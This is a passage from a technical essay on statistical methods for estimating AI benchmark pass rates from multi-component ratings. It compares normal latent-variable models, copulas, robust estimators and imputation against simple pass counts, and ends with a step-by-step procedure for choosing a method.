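$\Delta = N \sum_{a,b} \dfrac{(p_{ab} - \hat\pi_{ab})^2}{\hat\pi_{ab}}$,

where $p_{ab}$ is the observed share of outputs with ratings $a$ and $b$, $\hat\pi_{ab}$ is the share that the normal model predicts, and $N$ is the number of outputs. If the components have $n_A$ and $n_B$ categories, the test has $(n_A - 1)(n_B - 1) - 1$ degrees of freedom. That is 15 for two five-point ratings and zero for two yes/no checks.

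In one of their simulations, 20% of respondents gave the same answer to both questions regardless of content, and the others answered the two independently. The polychoric correlation averaged 0.23, which a researcher might easily mistake for a real but weak relationship. With 500 respondents, the test rejected normality in 99.9% of samples. An AI judge that sometimes gave every component the same rating would produce a similar pattern of ratings.

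A benchmark of 77 tasks is much too small for this test. By a rough calculation, the test would detect the same pattern only about one time in three. The table has 25 cells, so each would contain about three outputs on average, and the chi-squared approximation is poor with such small counts.

Foldnes and Grønneberg propose a parametric bootstrap instead. The analyst simulates many datasets from the fitted normal model, measures how badly the model fits each one, and checks whether it fits the real data worse than nearly all of them. At realistic sample sizes, this test gave fewer false alarms and had more power than an established alternative when there were ten or more components. Their R package, *Discnorm*, runs the test. If the data pass, the analyst can still assume non-normal distributions for the individual latent scores, because the test concerns only how the scores vary together.

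When Moss and Grønneberg applied the test to the personality questions, it rejected normality for 287 of the 300 pairs. Rejection does not identify the true distribution, and with thousands of respondents it can result from a misfit too small to affect a pass rate. Acceptance is also limited evidence. Kampen and Weeren point out that a good fit for one pair is not evidence about larger groups of variables, and that the test almost always accepts normality when the two ratings are unrelated.

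Some older simulations that seemed to show polychoric correlations were robust to non-normal data had produced data indistinguishable from data with normal latent scores. Welz, Mair and Alfons (2025) explain why in *Robust Estimation of Polychoric Correlation*, citing work by Grønneberg and Foldnes. The simulations started with normal scores, reshaped each one separately to be skewed or heavy-tailed, and then cut them into categories. But cutting a reshaped score at one point gives the same categories as cutting the original score at another. A realistic simulation of an AI benchmark has to change how the components fail together, for instance by adding a gate or mixing two kinds of task.

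### The bootstrap correction in MUSE

The bootstrap correction in the MUSE trial cannot remove an error that comes from assuming the wrong distribution. To see why, suppose the true effect is $\theta$, the estimate is $\hat\theta$, and $\theta^*$ is the value that the fitted model would reach with unlimited patients. The error has two parts:

$\hat\theta - \theta = (\hat\theta - \theta^*) + (\theta^* - \theta)$.

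Resampling shows how estimates vary around the value the same model gives for the whole sample. It can therefore estimate only the average of the first part, and not the second part, which is the error from using the wrong model.

In the benchmark example, suppose an analyst resampled 77 of AI model A's scores many times and fitted a normal curve to each set. The average estimated pass rate would stay within half a point of 34%, so the estimated bias would be almost zero, although the true error is 21 points. The estimates would have a standard deviation of only 3 points, so the method would look 3.6 times as precise as counting passes. The 95% interval would run from about 28% to 40%, far below the true pass rate of 55%.

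A separate problem is that McMenamin and colleagues corrected the estimate in MUSE by using the resampled average, which moves it in the opposite direction from the usual correction. The table shows both corrections for all three methods.

| Method | Original log odds ratio | Resampled average | Usual correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-variable | 0.641 | 0.682 | 0.600 |
| Augmented binary | 0.580 | 0.608 | 0.552 |
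| Standard binary | 0.763 | 0.809 | 0.717 |

They take the shift of 0.04 as support for the correction, because it is about as large as the bias in their simulations. But the simulated bias was towards no effect, so if resampling had reproduced it, the resampled average would have been below 0.641.

All three estimates moved away from zero, by 5% to 6% of their original size. The estimate from the standard binary method, which does not assume that any component is normal, moved the most in absolute terms. McMenamin and colleagues attribute its shift to imprecision. The simplest explanation for all three shifts is the small-sample bias that commonly exaggerates log odds ratios. If that is the cause, the usual correction is the right one. Under either explanation, the shifts are not evidence about normality.

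### Comparing the model with the count

The plain count is unbiased whatever the distribution, so a large gap between it and the model is evidence against the model. If the count has variance $V$ and the model has relative precision $R$, then under a correct model the gap has a standard error of

$\sqrt{V(1 - 1/R)}$.

Economists call this kind of comparison a Hausman test. With 77 tasks, a pass rate near 50% and $R = 1.57$, the standard error of the difference is about 3.4 points, so the 21-point gap for AI model A would be obvious.

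Smaller errors are a greater concern. Suppose the model has a bias of $b$. Its mean squared error is $V/R + b^2$, and the count's is $V$. The two are equal when

$b = \sqrt{V(1 - 1/R)}$,

which is exactly the standard error of the gap. A bias large enough to cancel the whole gain in precision is therefore only one standard error in size, and a test at the 5% level would detect it only 17% of the time. Adding tasks does not help, because the bias that cancels the gain shrinks at the same rate as the standard error.

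A fixed bias becomes easier to detect as tasks are added, but it also matters more. If the normal curve is off by 3 points and $R$ is 1.57, the model is more accurate than the count only on benchmarks with fewer than about 100 tasks. A developer with 1,000 tasks should be much more reluctant to use a normal model than one with 77.

So if the threshold model agrees with the count on one benchmark, an analyst can rule out large errors. But showing that the model is an improvement requires more data than the benchmark provides, such as results for many earlier AI models.

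### The alternatives

The table shows the results of several methods for AI models A and B, assuming unlimited data. The robust fit gives the zeros no weight.

| Method | Main assumption | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of passes | None about the distribution | 55% | 39% |
| One normal curve | All scores come from one normal curve | 34% | 36% |
| Censored normal curve | A zero is the low end of the same curve | 34% | 36% |
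| Two-part model | Outputs that get through the gate have normal scores | 55% | 39% |
| Robust normal fit | Most scores are normal and the others don't matter | 69% | 43% |
| Normal copula with observed distributions | Only the relationship between components is normal | 55% | 39% |

**Censored models** treat a zero as some unknown value at or below zero. They suit a scale that ends too soon, such as one where many outputs get full marks but still differ in quality. They do not help with a gate, because A's zeros are not the tail of a curve centred on 88. To produce 20% of outputs below zero, the censored curve has to be even wider than the ordinary one.

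Scores that cluster exactly at the threshold need a different correction. In MUSE, for example, an improvement of exactly 4 points on the SLEDAI counted as a success. The analyst can treat such a score as an ordinal component with many categories, or integrate the normal curve to a point halfway between the passing value and the nearest failing one. Either way, a single smooth curve may not fit the scores if some values occur unusually often.

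A model with **skewed errors** replaces the normal distribution with one that has extra parameters for asymmetry. When the latent scores were skew-normal, Jin and Yang-Wallentin got the right correlation from a skew-normal model. But they had to start the fitting routine from 20 different points, because the likelihood was so flat that the routine often stopped in the wrong place or failed to converge. With three categories per component, the estimate was also much more variable, so the biased normal estimate could be closer to the truth in a small sample. For Pareto data, the skew-normal estimate was still 32% to 39% too low. A smooth skewed distribution also cannot represent a separate group of zeros.

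**Copulas** separate the distribution of each component from the relationship between components. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ give the share of outputs below any score on two components, their joint distribution is

$F(x_1, x_2) = C(F_1(x_1), F_2(x_2))$,

where the copula $C$ describes how the rankings on the two components go together. McMenamin and colleagues suggest copulas as a way to relax their normality assumption. An analyst can keep the normal copula, which is the relationship that a joint normal distribution implies, and take $F_1$ and $F_2$ directly from the data.

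Most of the gain disappears with a normal copula and the observed distributions. For two independent continuous components, each met by 80% of outputs, the relative precision falls from 1.62 under the normal model with an estimated correlation to about 1.09. The pass rate on each component is now estimated by counting, so the only improvement comes from estimating the relationship between the components more precisely.

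*Mathematical Framework for latentcor* (Huang, Müller and Gaynanova, 2022) describes software that estimates the correlations in a normal copula for continuous, yes/no, three-category and zero-inflated components. An analyst would have to merge categories to use it for 1-to-5 ratings. Its treatment of zeros also does not solve the gate problem for several components, because a normal copula makes the same error as the normal model of four ratings, predicting a pass rate of 42% when the true rate is 37%. Other copulas allow joint failure to be more common than joint excellence, which is closer to the effect of a gate. But if the benchmark records gate failures, modelling them directly is simpler than finding a copula that reproduces their effect.

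**Robust estimators** reduce the influence of observations that the normal model cannot explain. Welz and colleagues describe the latent scores as a mixture,

$G = (1 - \varepsilon)\,\Phi_2 + \varepsilon H$,

where $\Phi_2$ is a bivariate normal distribution and $H$ can be anything. The share $\varepsilon$ is unknown but less than half. Their method compares the observed and predicted counts in each cell of the table and gives less weight to cells that fit badly. In a personality survey, it changed some correlations by as much as 0.3, probably because some people had answered carelessly. If the normal model is correct, the method loses no precision in large samples.

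*Robust estimation of polyserial correlation coefficients* (Welz, 2026) is about estimating the correlation between a continuous score and an ordinal one. A single outlier can make the standard estimate arbitrarily bad. A robust estimator that is 2% less efficient than the standard one provides substantial protection, and it usually takes less than two seconds to compute.

A psychologist can reasonably ignore a careless answer because it contains no information about personality, but a benchmark has to count an unusable file because it is a real failure. A robust fit that ignored A's zeros would estimate a pass rate of 69%, which is correct only for outputs that pass the gate. Robust methods are therefore useful for the second part of a two-part model, and their weights can help find outputs that need review. Both papers deal with pairs of components, so an analyst would still have to extend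 the methods to a full rubric.

**Imputation** uses the model only for missing results, as in the diabetes trials that Ma and colleagues simulated. With log-normal data, the bias in the difference between treatments was only about 0.1 percentage points. This was an easy test because the distribution was only mildly skewed, but imputation also limits the error in worse cases. If the model fills in 15% of the results and its pass rate for those is off by 10 percentage points, the overall pass rate is off by only 1.5 points. A developer could use imputation for runs lost to server failures. If no results are missing, the method simply counts the passes.

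### Choosing a method

Analysts should choose a method before seeing the new AI model's results, because those who try several and keep the narrowest interval will often pick a wrong one. The following procedure uses archived runs from earlier AI models.

1. **Write the pass rule as code and count the passes.** The count and its interval go into the final report whatever else the analyst does.
2. **Separate known causes of failure.** Set aside outputs that failed a gate, and look at different types of task separately. If the archive does not record why an output got zero, someone should read a sample of the zeros.
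3. **Plot what remains.** For continuous scores, look for ties at the threshold, long tails and several peaks. For ratings, compare the observed tables with the fitted ones, including how often three or four components fail together.
4. **List a few candidate methods.** A reasonable list is the count, a two-part normal model, and a two-part model with one change that the plots suggest, such as a logarithm.
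5. **Test them on samples with a known answer.** Take a large set of archived runs and treat its counted pass rate as the truth. Draw many sets of 77 tasks, apply each method, and record the bias, the mean squared error and how often the interval contains the truth.
6. **Repeat the test on simulated data.** Vary the share of gate failures, the mixture of tasks and the correlation between components beyond what the archive contains, because the next AI model may fail in new ways.
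7. **Check held-out tasks.** For each earlier AI model, fit the method to half the tasks and predict the share of passes in the other half. Compare its squared errors with those from using the first half's count as the prediction.

The analyst has to average the last step over many AI models and many random splits. With 77 tasks split in two, the pass rate counted in the held-out half has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, which is larger than most differences between methods. The averaged results are still not independent, because all the AI models attempted the same tasks. If tasks come in groups, such as several from one code repository, each group should stay in the same half.

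Success in these tests should be measured by the error in the pass rate. A general measure of fit, such as the likelihood of the held-out scores, depends on how well a method describes the whole distribution, so it can miss a small error at the threshold even though that error matters more.

For comparisons between AI models, the analyst should also test the error in the difference. The errors cancel if both AI models' scores have the same shape, but they don't for A and B. The single normal curve puts the pass rate 21 points too low for A and only 3 points too low for B, so the estimated difference is off by about 18 points. An archive of similar AI models would not reveal this error, so the test should include pairs that differ in how often they fail the gate.

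The analyst can use a method for the new AI model if it has a lower mean squared error than the count in all these tests and its 95% intervals contain the truth close to 95% of the time. If the new estimate then differs from the count by more than twice the standard error of the difference, the analyst should report the count as the main result and look for the cause. If no method passes, the analyst should use the count. With few archived runs, often no method will pass, and running more tasks will then be a safer way to narrow the interval than assuming a distribution.
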